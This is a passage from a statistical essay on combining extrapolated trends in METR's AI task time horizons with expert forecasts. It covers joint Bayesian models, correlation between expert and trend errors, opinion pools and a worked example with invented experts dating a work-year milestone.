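Reading from the right, the terms show which drifts are plausible given the history, the range of future paths each drift implies, and the extra weight given to paths that pass near the forecast. The result usually has no exact formula, so Davydenko and Fildes use Markov chain Monte Carlo. The computer gives every unknown a starting value and then redraws each one in turn, given the current values of the others. After enough rounds, the draws represent the posterior, and their percentiles give forecast intervals.

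The expert can forecast any function of the series, such as its sum over a year, not just a single future value. This is useful for AI timelines because experts have answered different questions about the same curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, which is a future value of a series. A forecast of when AI will complete eight-hour tasks also concerns a function of that series, the first date on which it passes eight hours.

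### Why the forecast changes the slope

In an extrapolated series, a high future value and a steep drift go together. Evidence for one is therefore evidence for the other. Suppose the analyst has n past steps, each with noise of variance σ². Her estimate of the drift has variance σ²/n, and her extrapolation h steps ahead has variance hσ² + h²σ²/n, of which the second part comes from not knowing the drift exactly. The covariance between the drift and the future value is hσ²/n. The usual formula for updating normal variables then gives

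$$\hat\delta_{\text{new}} = \hat\delta + \frac{h\sigma^2/n}{h\sigma^2 + h^2\sigma^2/n + \tau^2}\,\big(f - \hat y_{T+h}\big)$$

The bracket is the surprise, the gap between the expert's forecast and the extrapolation.

Davydenko and Fildes illustrate the model with the share price of Hewlett-Packard. They use 125 trading days of history and an analyst's target price for 125 trading days later. The extrapolation has a standard error of $5.18, and in one of their settings the analyst's target has a standard error of $10. If the target is $10 above the extrapolation, the forecast for that day rises by about $2.10. Half of the increase comes from a steeper drift, and half from the possibility that the random steps will add up to a gain.

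Averaging two finished forecasts changes the forecast for the target day but leaves the drift as estimated from the historical data. The joint model also changes the forecasts for every day before and after the target.

The drift in an AI trend is the pace at which the time horizon doubles. Suppose the experts' dates for a work-month milestone persuade the analyst that future doublings will take 22% longer than the 129 days in Malo and colleagues' fit. From a starting horizon of 12 hours, this slower pace delays the projected work-month milestone by about three and a half months and the work-year milestone by seven, even if no expert has given a date for the work-year.

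The more rigid the trend, the less the experts can move the forecast. When Davydenko and Fildes let the drift itself change over time, the joint forecast almost exactly matched the analyst's target, but its interval was much wider. They preferred the constant drift because the extra parameter was not statistically significant. A straight line through METR's data with only its statistical error would leave the experts little influence. Adding structural uncertainty about the future pace would give them much more. The size of that uncertainty therefore determines both the width of the trend forecast and the panel's weight relative to it.

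### How well the model performed

Davydenko and Fildes compare the joint model's forecast of the share price on the target day with that of the optimal linear combination, an average that weights each forecast by the inverse of its variance. When the analyst's error is $10, the joint model's standard error is 4.05, 12% lower than the linear combination's 4.60. The improvement falls to 2.6% for a very good analyst, with an error of $3, and to 2.2% for a very poor one, with an error of $30.

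These are standard errors implied by the models, not errors measured against actual prices. The gain is also hard to explain. Davydenko and Fildes attribute it to information about the drift that the linear combination discards. But the analyst's forecast depends on the series only through the price on the target day, so Bayes' rule requires only the extrapolated distribution for that day and the size of her error. If both are normal, the result is exactly the linear combination, with its standard error of 4.60. The difference presumably comes from the priors or simulation error, and there is little reason to expect a similar gain for a milestone date. The advantage of a joint model is that it also handles dates the expert didn't forecast, new data, and related errors.

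The joint model also had an advantage on other dates in a test with simulated experts. Davydenko and Fildes generated target prices by adding random errors to the real price at the end of the six months, then made new forecasts every day for shorter horizons. At 40 days ahead, the joint model's mean absolute error was about half that of the drift model when the experts were very accurate, and 2% lower when they were poor. At horizons of up to ten days, the two models' errors hardly differed. The simulated experts had exactly the kind of error that the model assumes, so this test is not evidence of how real experts behave.

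Their other test used 27 months of data on short-term departures from Australia, up to March 2006, and three real annual forecasts that Tourism Research Australia published in April 2006. ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models, showed no trend in the 27 months, and exponential smoothing showed a decline, but departures then rose strongly.

| Months ahead | Automatic ARIMA | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
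| 1 | 0.092 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.177 |
| 15 | 0.489 | 0.226 |

The figures are mean absolute errors. The joint model was slightly less accurate at one month, probably because it ignored short-term patterns that ARIMA picked up, but more than twice as accurate at 15 months. AI timelines resemble the 15-month case, with a short series and a distant target. But the evidence is weak, because the 33-month test period contains only two separate 15-month spans. The result therefore largely reflects one agency's correct view that travel would grow.

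### Relating the experts' errors to the trend's error

Davydenko and Fildes assume that the expert's error is unrelated to every other variable in the model. This is doubtful even in their stock example, because the analyst has surely looked at the price chart. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold and suggest estimating the relation from past forecasts and outcomes. For a distant AI milestone there are no such outcomes, so the person building the model has to specify the relation herself.

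Let θ be the true date of the milestone. The crossing date from the trend fit is

$$d^* = \theta + e_T$$

where the error $e_T$ has variance $V_T$, including structural uncertainty. The date from expert i in group g is

$$f_{ig} = \theta + c + h_g + u_{ig}$$

with the same shared, group and individual parts as in the covariance model for experts alone. What is new is that the shared part can depend on the trend's error:

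$$c = \lambda e_T + c_0$$

The coefficient λ is the fraction of the trend's error that the experts repeat. If the trend date is two years too early and λ is 0.5, the analyst expects the panel to be one year too early for the same reason. The remainder $c_0$ is error common to the experts but not to the trend. The covariance between the panel's shared error and the trend's error is $\lambda V_T$.

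Since $e_T$ is $d^* - \theta$, each forecast becomes

$$f_{ig} = \lambda d^* + (1-\lambda)\,\theta + c_0 + h_g + u_{ig}$$

An expert's date is thus a mixture of the trend date, the truth and errors unrelated to the trend. The analyst can solve for the part about the truth. If $\bar f$ is the panel's average and R is the variance that the last three terms contribute to it, the quantity

$$q = \frac{\bar f - \lambda d^*}{1-\lambda}$$

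estimates θ with variance $R/(1-\lambda)^2$ and an error unrelated to the trend's. She can now combine it with the trend date in the ordinary way:

$$\hat\theta = d^* + \frac{V_T}{V_T + R/(1-\lambda)^2}\,(q - d^*)$$

If the trend date has a standard deviation of 2 years and the panel average has one of 3 years, the combined date has a standard deviation of 1.7 years when λ is 0. When λ is 0.75, the correlation between the two errors is 0.5 and the combined standard deviation is 1.96 years, so the panel adds almost nothing to the trend. When λ is 1, the experts repeat the trend's entire error, and their forecasts add no information about θ beyond what the trend provides.

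### What the data can identify

The measured horizons determine the trend's intercept, slope, and scatter around the line. The experts' dates contain information about the group and individual variances if there are several groups with several members each. Neither source contains information about the variance of $c_0$.

The data provide almost no information about λ either, because the only evidence is a single gap between the panel's average and the trend date. With the standard deviations above, that gap would have a standard deviation of 3.6 years if the errors were unrelated and 1.5 years if their correlation were 0.9. A gap of 1.8 years, for example, would be only 1.3 times as likely under the high correlation as under unrelated errors.

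Asking the panel every year to forecast the horizon at year-end could help more. Each year would yield one error for the trend and one for the panel, and after enough years the analyst could estimate their covariance. Until then, λ, the variance of $c_0$ and the structural part of $V_T$ all rest on her priors, and her posteriors will stay close to those priors, so she should publish them next to the result.

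### Removing the published trend from a forecast

For an expert who has used a published trend date, the analyst can try to take the trend back out. Suppose the expert gives weight w to the published date d and the rest to a *private signal* q, the date she would have given on her private information alone:

$$f = w\,d + (1-w)\,q$$

Solving for q gives

$$q = \frac{f - w\,d}{1-w} = f + \frac{w}{1-w}\,(f - d)$$

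If her forecast is 2030.5, the published trend date is 2028.7 and w is 0.5, her private signal is 2032.3. She moved 1.8 years from that signal, halfway to the trend date, so the analyst has to add 1.8 years to her forecast to recover it.

This is the joint model's formula with w in place of λ. An analyst who replaces f with q and also keeps the covariance $wV_T$ in her model therefore corrects for the same overlap twice.

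The private signal is less certain than the forecast. The error in f is w times the trend's error plus 1 − w times the private error, so if these are unrelated and f has variance $V_f$, the variance of the private signal is

$$V_q = \frac{V_f - w^2 V_T}{(1-w)^2}$$

The following table again uses standard deviations of 2 years for the trend and 3 years for the forecast. The last column shows the result if the analyst corrects the forecast date but leaves its standard deviation at 3 years.

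| w | Private signal | Its standard deviation | Combined date | Combined date, spread left at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2030.5 | 3.0 years | 2029.3 | 2029.3 |
| 0.25 | 2031.1 | 3.9 years | 2029.2 | 2029.4 |
| 0.5 | 2032.3 | 5.7 years | 2029.1 | 2029.8 |
| 0.8 | 2037.7 | 12.7 years | 2028.9 | 2031.5 |
| 0.9 | 2046.7 | 24 years | 2028.8 | 2034.2 |

The private signal is extremely sensitive to w. An error of 0.1 in w shifts the signal by most of a year when w is around 0.5, and by several years when w is around 0.8. The combined date barely moves if the analyst widens the private signal as she shifts it, because a distant signal then gets very little weight. If she doesn't widen it, the combined date can end up later than both the trend and the expert's own forecast.

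She may also be wrong about d. METR's fits from January 2026 put the work-year between November 2027 and January 2030, depending on where the data begin. At w = 0.5, an expert's private signal is about 2033.1 if the expert had the earliest date in mind and 2031.0 if the expert had the latest.

### What is known about w

If an expert weights her evidence optimally and her private signal has variance $V_q$, she will choose $w = V_q/(V_q + V_T)$. Her forecast would then already be the best combination of the trend and her private signal, so the analyst should adopt it unchanged. Adding the trend again would make the forecast worse.

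This doesn't carry over to a panel. If ten experts each have an independent private signal as accurate as the trend, each gives the trend a weight of one half, and so does their average. The trend should get only one eleventh, because it is one of eleven equally accurate signals. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, prove for company earnings that the average forecast gives too much weight to what all the analysts know, even if each analyst forecasts sensibly. Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, found the same in forecasts of economic growth, where a simple adjustment reduced the errors by 5%.

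Kim and colleagues' remedy is to add a positive multiple of the latest change in the average forecast, since new private information shows up in the changes. Copying this for AI timelines would be risky. Experts often move their dates because of a new measurement that everyone has seen, and the adjustment would then give that public news too much weight.

The assumption of optimal weights is doubtful. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, find that professional economic forecasters are strongly overconfident in their private information, which implies a w below the optimum. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, however, reports that users of the earnings-forecasting site Estimize who had viewed more public information gave their private information too little weight, which made their individual forecasts better but the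 consensus worse. Experiments confirmed the effect, and the site switched to collecting forecasts blind. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that stock analysts over-weighted private information more when their forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus, and sometimes under-weighted it when their forecasts were more pessimistic, which suggests that incentives affect the weighting.

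These results come from company earnings and economic statistics, so we can't take a number for AI from them. They are still a reason to let w differ between forecasters, since a lab employee with a reason to sound optimistic and an academic with a reason to sound cautious may treat the same chart very differently.

Asking the expert for w is better than assuming a value. The question could be, "If METR found an error in its data and the trend date moved a year later, how much later would your date be?" An answer of four months implies w = 0.33. The question has to be about a correction to the data, because a real slowdown in progress would also change her private view.

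A different approach avoids w altogether. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes asking each expert for her own estimate and for her guess at the average of everyone else's. An expert whose private information points to a late date will expect the others to be earlier than she is, closer to the shared information. The gap between the average estimate $\bar f$ and the average guess $\bar g$ therefore shows in which direction the private information points. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends

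$$\hat\theta = \bar f + 2(\bar f - \bar g)$$

If the experts' average is 2030.5 and they expect the others to average 2030.2, the estimate becomes 2031.1. Rilling proves that, in his model of a large crowd, a multiplier of up to 2 never gives a larger expected squared error than the simple average. The method beat the simple average in all twelve sets of experimental data and was the best of seven methods in eight of them.

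The size of the gain depended on the task. The typical error fell by 30% when judges estimated the bias of coins and each had seen some flips that the others hadn't. When judges predicted the winners of college basketball games, it fell by only 3% in one set and less than 1% in the other. Dating an AI milestone is more like predicting a game than estimating the bias of a coin. The theory also assumes that private errors cancel out in a large crowd, but errors caused by an event that nobody foresees don't cancel.

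### Surprises that nobody foresees

An expert who has never seen METR's chart will still share some of its error, since the future can depart from the trend in ways that she doesn't anticipate either. Let $V_S$ be the part of $V_T$ due to changes in the future pace, and φ the fraction of such a change that the expert's private information fails to foresee. If the rest of her private error is unrelated to the trend's, then

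$$\lambda = w + (1-w)\,\varphi\,\frac{V_S}{V_T}$$

In the earlier estimate for a work-year horizon, the statistical error was 157 days and the structural error about 380 days, so $V_S/V_T$ is about 0.85. With φ = 0.5, λ is 0.43 for an expert who ignores the chart and 0.71 for one who gives it half the weight.

Removing the published trend from the experts' dates therefore solves only part of the problem. The larger unknown in this example is φ, which depends on how much the experts know about the future pace. People inside AI companies have seen unreleased models and know what their employers plan to spend on computing, so φ should be lower for them than for outsiders. But no record of past forecasts is long enough to estimate it. A uniform prior for φ between 0.3 and 0.9 would be reasonable. The analyst should also avoid values of λ very close to 1, where the correction divides by a number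 close to zero.

### Expert opinion as a prior on the slope

The analyst can ask experts how fast the horizon will double, rather than asking for dates, and use their answers as a prior for the trend's slope. Davydenko and Fildes are sceptical of this approach because experts can rarely put a distribution on the parameters of a statistical model. The doubling time is an exception because it has a plain meaning and AI forecasters often discuss it.

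The expert's prior should apply to the future pace of progress, not to the fitted historical slope. Suppose an expert expects a doubling time of 180 days with a standard deviation of 40, while the fit gives 129 days with a standard deviation of 13. If the analyst applies the prior to the fitted slope, the precise historical estimate dominates and the result is 134 days. But the expert thinks progress will slow down, and she doesn't dispute the 2023–2026 trend, which is much weaker evidence about the future pace. If the analyst applies her opinion to the future pace, with the earlier structural uncertainty of s = 0.4, the result is about 167 days. Over the 7.38 doublings from 12 hours to a work-year, the difference adds up to eight months.

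This method suits cases where experts think in terms of growth rates and the milestone lies on the measured scale. It has the same double-counting problem as the other methods. A prior should be formed without the data it will be combined with, but an expert who arrived at 180 days by looking at METR's chart and adding some caution has already used that data.

### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Writing down a full probability model for several forecasters' distributions, with all their biases and connections, is hard. *Bayesian predictive synthesis* asks for less. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, give its central formula:

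$$p(y \mid h_1,\dots,h_J) = \int \alpha(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_J)\,\prod_{j} h_j(x_j)\,dx_1\cdots dx_J$$

Here y is the outcome, and $h_j$ is the distribution that forecaster j reports. The function α is the analyst's own distribution for the outcome if each forecaster had named one exact value $x_j$. To apply the formula to a milestone, she independently draws one date from the trend's distribution and one from each expert's, works out what she would believe if those dates were their exact forecasts, and averages over many such draws. Drawing the dates independently doesn't assume that the forecasters are independent, because she models their biases and overlaps in α.

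If everything is normally distributed, α is a regression of the outcome on the forecasts. Its coefficients depend on how the analyst expects the forecasts to vary with one another and with the outcome, and the forecasters' stated variances add to the final uncertainty. With exact point forecasts, this reduces to the joint normal model for dates described above. The coefficients don't have to be positive or sum to one, and there is an intercept, so the regression can correct for forecasters who all err on the same side. If all their dates are too late, for example, it can give a date earlier than any of them, which a weighted average cannot do.

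McAlinn and West let the coefficients change over time and tested the method on US inflation from 1990 to 2014, using four statistical models as the forecasters. The method's point forecasts were at least 10% more accurate than those of each model and each other method of combining them. They fitted separate coefficients for forecasts one quarter and four quarters ahead, because a model that forecasts well at short range can do very poorly at long range.

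The method needs a long record of outcomes to learn the coefficients. McAlinn and West had decades of quarterly outcomes, whereas a milestone arrives once. *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2023) notes that the method accepts reports from human experts but that most applications combine statistical models. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) points out that the formula also leaves α entirely to the analyst. Without a record, she must therefore choose λ and the shared variance by judgment again. Synthesis suits questions that recur and resolve, such as the time horizon at the end of each quarter.

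### An opinion pool

An opinion pool is much simpler. The analyst gives each distribution a weight and adds them up. The pool's mean is the weighted average of the means, and Wang and colleagues give its variance as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \mu_{\text{pool}})^2$$

where $w_i$ is now the weight of source i. The last term adds the disagreement between the sources to their own uncertainty. For a trend date of 2028.7 ± 2 years and an expert date of 2030.5 ± 3, equal weights give 2029.6 with a standard deviation of 2.7 years. That is wider than the trend alone, whereas the joint model gives 1.9 years at λ = 0.5.

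If the expert has copied the trend, pooling correctly returns the trend's distribution unchanged, so repetition doesn't create false precision. Repetition can still distort the pool's mean, because ten experts who copied the same chart get ten shares of the weight. If the sources are independent, the pool is too wide. Wang and colleagues explain that pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident result, while pooling overconfident ones can improve calibration. Experts' ranges for AI dates are probably too narrow, so some extra width may do more good than harm.

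A pool is the better choice when the sources disagree about basic assumptions. If an expert believes that METR's tasks have nothing to do with the milestone, a compromise between her date and the trend date makes little sense, because one of them is roughly right and the other is not. The pool keeps both possibilities, so its distribution can have two peaks. It is also a reasonable fallback for an analyst who can't defend any value of λ. The joint model makes better use of the experts' knowledge when they agree that the trend is relevant but differ about the pace.

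### The algorithm

For milestones on a measured trend, the joint model doesn't need special software. The procedure below simulates many futures from the trend alone, then weights each one by how well it fits the experts' dates. Those dates all have to refer to the same milestone, with their ranges already widened for overconfidence and any chance of "never" removed. If some experts dated a different milestone, each simulated future can include a date for that milestone too, so their forecasts can be used without a separate estimate of the lag. If a handful of futures gets nearly all the weight, the experts' dates conflict seriously with the trend, and the analyst should find out why before switching to Markov chain Monte Carlo for a smoother answer.

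```
INPUT
  release dates and horizons, with a flag for models known only
      to lie above the measurement ceiling
  H_star   threshold that defines the milestone
  f[i]     date given by expert i, and the expert's group
  p_never  probability that a halt or a plateau prevents the milestone
  priors for the gap to real work (g), the structural spread (s),
      lambda, and the variances C (shared), H (group), U (individual)

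STEP 1: simulate futures from the trend alone
  fit log2(horizon) = a + b * date, with censored models included
  for k = 1 to N:
      draw a, b from the posterior of the fit
      draw g and s from their priors
      draw eps from Normal(0, s^2)
      n = log2(H_star) + g - (a + b * today)
      if n <= 0: reject the draw and try again
      theta[k] = today + (n / b) * exp(eps)
  d_star = mean of theta
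  V_T    = variance of theta

STEP 2: weight each future by the experts' dates
  for k = 1 to N:
      draw lambda, C, H, U from their priors
      C0 = C - lambda^2 * V_T
      if C0 < 0: draw lambda, C, H, U again
      for every expert i:
          mean[i] = lambda * d_star + (1 - lambda) * theta[k]
      for every pair of experts i, j:
          cov[i,j] = C0
          if i and j are in the same group: add H
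          if i = j: add U
      weight[k] = multivariate normal density of f, given mean and cov
  divide all weights by their sum

STEP 3: read off the forecast
  F(t) = (1 - p_never) * total weight of futures with theta[k] <= t
  report the dates at which F reaches 10%, 50% and 90%,
      and "none" for any level that F never reaches

STEP 4: test the assumptions
  repeat steps 2 and 3 with lambda fixed at 0, 0.5 and 0.9
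  repeat steps 1 to 3 with a smaller and a larger s
  report every result next to the main one
```

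## A worked estimate for a one-year task horizon

This example combines five forecasts into one date and shows all the arithmetic. The experts and their correlations are invented, so the result is not a prediction.

The milestone is a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one work-year. METR counts only coherent pieces of work, so solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row does not count as a 1,000-hour task. It measures a task's length by how long the work would take someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who would need longer than an experienced employee.

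| Source | Date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2028.7 | 1.5 years |
| Expert 1 | 2028.5 | 3 years |
| Expert 2 | 2029.5 | 3 years |
| Expert 3 | 2031.0 | 3 years |
| Expert 4 | 2033.0 | 3 years |

The decimals are fractions of a year, so 2028.7 is September 2028, the same date that the 129-day doubling time gave earlier. None of the dates account for the chance that AI never reaches the milestone.

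The four experts have the same standard deviation and the same correlations, so the weight formula gives them equal weights. That makes it possible to replace them with their average, 2030.5, which is 1.8 years later than the trend. Only three quantities are then needed: the trend's variance $V_T$, the variance $V_E$ of the experts' average, and the covariance C between the two errors. The experts' total weight, the combined date and its variance are

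$$w_E = \frac{V_T - C}{V_T + V_E - 2C}, \qquad \hat\theta = 2028.7 + 1.8\,w_E, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{V_T V_E - C^2}{V_T + V_E - 2C}$$

### Version (a): every source is independent

The trend has a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. Each expert has a variance of 9, and the average of four independent experts has a variance of 9/4 = 2.25, the same as the trend. With C = 0,

$$w_E = \frac{2.25}{4.5} = 0.5, \qquad \hat\theta = 2028.7 + 0.9 = 2029.6, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{2.25 \times 2.25}{4.5} = 1.125$$

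The combined date is halfway between the trend estimate and the expert estimate, with a standard deviation of √1.125 = 1.06 years. The 90% interval, 1.645 standard deviations either side, runs from 2027.9 to 2031.3.

### Version (b): the experts are correlated with one another

Now suppose any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of their average rises to 9 × (0.6 + 0.4/4) = 6.3, and

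$$w_E = \frac{2.25}{8.55} = 0.263, \qquad \hat\theta = 2028.7 + 0.47 = 2029.2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{2.25 \times 6.3}{8.55} = 1.66$$

The standard deviation is 1.29 years. The four experts now count as only 1.4 independent experts, so the combined date moves about five months back towards the trend.

The invented dates fit this correlation quite well. Their variance around their average is 3.8, and the expected variance under the model is 9 × (1 − 0.6) = 3.6. If the experts were independent, the expected variance would be 9, though four dates are too few to rule out independence.

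An analyst has good reason to assume some correlation among real forecasters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes several prominent forecasters becoming much more alarmed within a few weeks. The most influential new evidence was a single report, METR's November study of Anthropic.

### Version (c): the experts are also correlated with the trend

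Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and a LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, both draw on METR's doubling times, as other forecasters do. The LessWrong post's three-year median for AGI isn't based on the trend alone. The post also predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

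Suppose each expert's error has a correlation of 0.4 with the trend's error. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.5 × 3 = 1.8, and averaging the experts doesn't reduce it, because all four have the same covariance with the trend. Then

$$w_E = \frac{2.25 - 1.8}{8.55 - 3.6} = \frac{0.45}{4.95} = 0.091, \qquad \hat\theta = 2028.7 + 0.16 = 2028.9$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{2.25 \times 6.3 - 1.8^2}{4.95} = \frac{10.94}{4.95} = 2.21$$

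The standard deviation is 1.49 years, compared with 1.5 for the trend alone. Adding the four experts' forecasts moves the date by two months and makes the estimate about 1% more precise.

The full covariance matrix, with the trend in the first row and column, provides a check:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 1.8 & 1.8 & 1.8 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 9 & 5.4 & 5.4 & 5.4 \\ 1.8 & 5.4 & 9 & 5.4 & 5.4 \\ 1.8 & 5.4 & 5.4 & 9 & 5.4 \\ 1.8 & 5.4 & 5.4 & 5.4 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

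The trend has 0.909 of the weight and each expert has 0.0227. The trend's covariance with the combined error is 0.909 × 2.25 + 0.091 × 1.8 = 2.21. Each expert's covariance with that error is 0.909 × 1.8 + 0.0227 × (9 + 3 × 5.4) = 2.21. The two covariances are equal, as they must be when the weights are optimal, and both equal the variance of the combined date.

The experts add so little because they repeat a large fraction of the trend's error, λ = C/$V_T$ = 1.8/2.25 = 0.8. Removing the trend's contribution from their average leaves a private signal of 2037.7 with a standard deviation of 11 years, which gets hardly any weight in the combined estimate.

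Adding an unlimited number of experts of the same kind would only lower the standard deviation from 1.486 to 1.483. One expert whose correlation with the trend is 0.2 would lower it to 1.43, a larger reduction than the whole panel achieves. An analyst who has time for one more interview should therefore look for someone whose reasoning depends little on METR's chart.

### Version (d): the trend is less certain

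A standard deviation of 1.5 years is slightly wider than the earlier estimate, which allowed for statistical error and changes of pace, so it leaves little room for a change in the scale itself beyond the range of METR's tasks. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes covers 3.9 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, a similar stretch between 30 and 2,000 hours could bring the milestone forward by almost 17 months, and a steep stretch could delay it by as much or more.

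To allow for such doubts, version (d) doubles the trend's standard deviation to 3 years. This is a deliberately large value. The trend's variance becomes 9 and, with the correlation still at 0.4, the covariance becomes 0.4 × 3 × 3 = 3.6:

$$w_E = \frac{9 - 3.6}{15.3 - 7.2} = \frac{5.4}{8.1} = 0.667, \qquad \hat\theta = 2028.7 + 1.2 = 2029.9$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{9 \times 6.3 - 3.6^2}{8.1} = \frac{43.74}{8.1} = 5.4$$

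The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 2.32 years. Its date is a year later than in version (c), although the sources' dates are the same, because the weights have changed. The experts' average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, is now more accurate than the trend and gets two thirds of the weight.

| Version | Combined date | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Trend's weight | Each expert's weight | Chance before December 2026 |
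|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 2029.6 | 1.06 | 2027.9–2031.3 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.6% |
| (b) | 2029.2 | 1.29 | 2027.1–2031.3 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 4% |
| (c) | 2028.9 | 1.49 | 2026.4–2031.3 | 0.91 | 0.023 | 10% |
| (d) | 2029.9 | 2.32 | 2026.1–2033.7 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 10% |

From (a) to (c), the late end of the interval stays at 2031.3 while the early end moves back by a year and a half. The correlations make the forecast less certain, but they also shift weight to the trend, which has an earlier date than the experts' average. At the late end these two effects cancel. (With other dates they wouldn't.)

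Version (d) doubles the trend's standard deviation but keeps the correlation at 0.4, which halves λ from 0.8 to 0.4. This implicitly assumes that the experts repeat only 27% of the added error, since the variance grows by 6.75 and the covariance by only 1.8. That share may be too low, because if nobody knows how hard 500-hour tasks are for AI, the experts don't know either. If they repeat half of the added error, the covariance is 1.8 + 3.375 = 5.175, the correlation is 0.575, and the result is 2030.1 with a standard deviation of 2.46. The change is small here, but an analyst who raises the trend's variance should always check what that implies about the experts.

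### When the experts' weight turns negative

The experts' weight turns negative when C exceeds $V_T$, which happens once each expert's correlation with the trend passes 1.5/3 = 0.5. This limit is the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, as it was for Ann and Ben. The table below keeps everything else as in version (c).

| Correlation with the trend | Experts' total weight | Combined date | Standard deviation |
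|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 2028.9 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2028.7 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.14 | 2028.4 | 1.48 |
| 0.7 | −0.40 | 2028.0 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | −1.00 | 2026.9 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts between 2028.5 and 2033 give a combined estimate of November 2026, with the smallest standard deviation of all. The formula treats the experts' later dates as evidence that the trend's date is also too late, so it moves the estimate earlier.

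A correlation above 0.5 means that λ is greater than 1, so whenever the trend is a year too early, the experts would have to be more than a year too early. Copying the trend can't produce that, because an expert who copies it exactly makes the same error. The experts could be exaggerating the trend's error, but the analyst has more likely set the trend's standard deviation too low. An unforeseen slowdown that made the experts wrong by several years would probably make the extrapolated curve wrong by several years too, and a standard deviation of 1.5 years doesn't allow for that.

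She should therefore check the trend's standard deviation first. If it is 3 years instead of 1.5, the experts' weight stays positive at every possible correlation, though the trend's weight would turn negative above a correlation of 0.7 because the panel is then the more accurate source. If she still believes all her inputs, she should set the experts' weight to zero and report the trend alone, 2028.7 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. She shouldn't report a standard deviation of 0.95 years, since that precision depends on knowing the correlation far better than anyone does.

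### Removing dates that have already passed

Version (d) puts 10% of its probability before December 1, 2026, or 2026.92:

$$z = \frac{2026.92 - 2029.9}{2.32} = -1.28, \qquad \Phi(-1.28) = 0.10$$

No model had reached the milestone by then. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The 2,000-hour milestone is at least 50 times as long. An unreleased model may be ahead of the public ones, but it is unlikely to be that far ahead.

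The impossible dates come from the inputs, because a normal distribution centred on 2028.7 with a standard deviation of 3 years puts 28% of its probability before December 2026. Combining this distribution with the expert forecasts hides part of the problem but does not solve it.

The simplest fix is truncation, which removes the impossible part of the final distribution and rescales the rest to 100%. The same method accounts for the time that has passed since an expert's forecast. The new median is the point where the distribution from version (d) reaches a cumulative probability of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55. That is 0.125 standard deviations above the old mean, or 2029.9 + 0.125 × 2.32 = 2030.2.

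The alternative is to run the whole calculation on the logarithm of the waiting time, which rules out dates before December 2026 for every source.

| Source | Wait from December 2026 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1.78 years | 0.577 |
| Expert 1 | 1.58 | 0.457 |
| Expert 2 | 2.58 | 0.948 |
| Expert 3 | 4.08 | 1.406 |
| Expert 4 | 6.08 | 1.805 |

The analyst then needs a standard deviation on the log scale. In version (d), the combined wait is about 3 years, and each source has a standard deviation of 3 years. A lognormal wait whose mean and standard deviation are both 3 years has a log standard deviation of √ln 2 = 0.83, so she can use 0.83 for every source. This conversion is a convention and others are possible, but the result is close to the 0.90 that came from the AI Impacts survey answers.

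The weights are the same as in version (d), because they depend only on the correlations and on the ratio of the standard deviations. The experts' logarithms average 1.154, so the combined logarithm is 0.577/3 + 1.154 × 2/3 = 0.962. The median wait is $e^{0.962}$ = 2.62 years, which gives 2029.5. Combining the sources reduces the variance to 5.4/9 = 0.6 of its original size, so the log standard deviation is 0.83 × √0.6 = 0.645. The 90% interval for the wait is

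$$e^{0.962 \pm 1.645 \times 0.645} = 0.91 \text{ to } 7.56 \text{ years}$$

| | Normal, unrepaired | Truncated | Log waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% date | 2026.1 | 2027.4 | 2027.8 |
| Median | 2029.9 | 2030.2 | 2029.5 |
| 95% date | 2033.7 | 2033.8 | 2034.5 |
| Chance before December 2026 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance from December 2026 to February 2027 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| Chance from December 2026 to November 2027 | 10% | 11% | 7% |
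| Chance after November 2036 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The medians differ by eight months and move in opposite directions. Truncation removes early dates, so it can only move the median later. The log scale shrinks the gap between a six-year wait and a two-year wait, so experts who forecast late dates shift the median less.

Truncating the normal distribution probably moves the median too far into the future, because it adjusts for the milestone not having arrived yet as if the experts hadn't taken that into account. They knew this when they answered, and none of them would have named a date in the past.

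The two repairs also give different probabilities for the next few months. To go from 35 hours to 2,000 in three months, the horizon would have to double 5.8 times, or once every 15 days. The truncated normal's 2.2% chance of this looks far too high, while the log version's 0.01% looks about right. The log version also leaves a small chance that the wait will be more than ten years, which the truncated normal nearly excludes. For both reasons, the log version is the better repair for this milestone.

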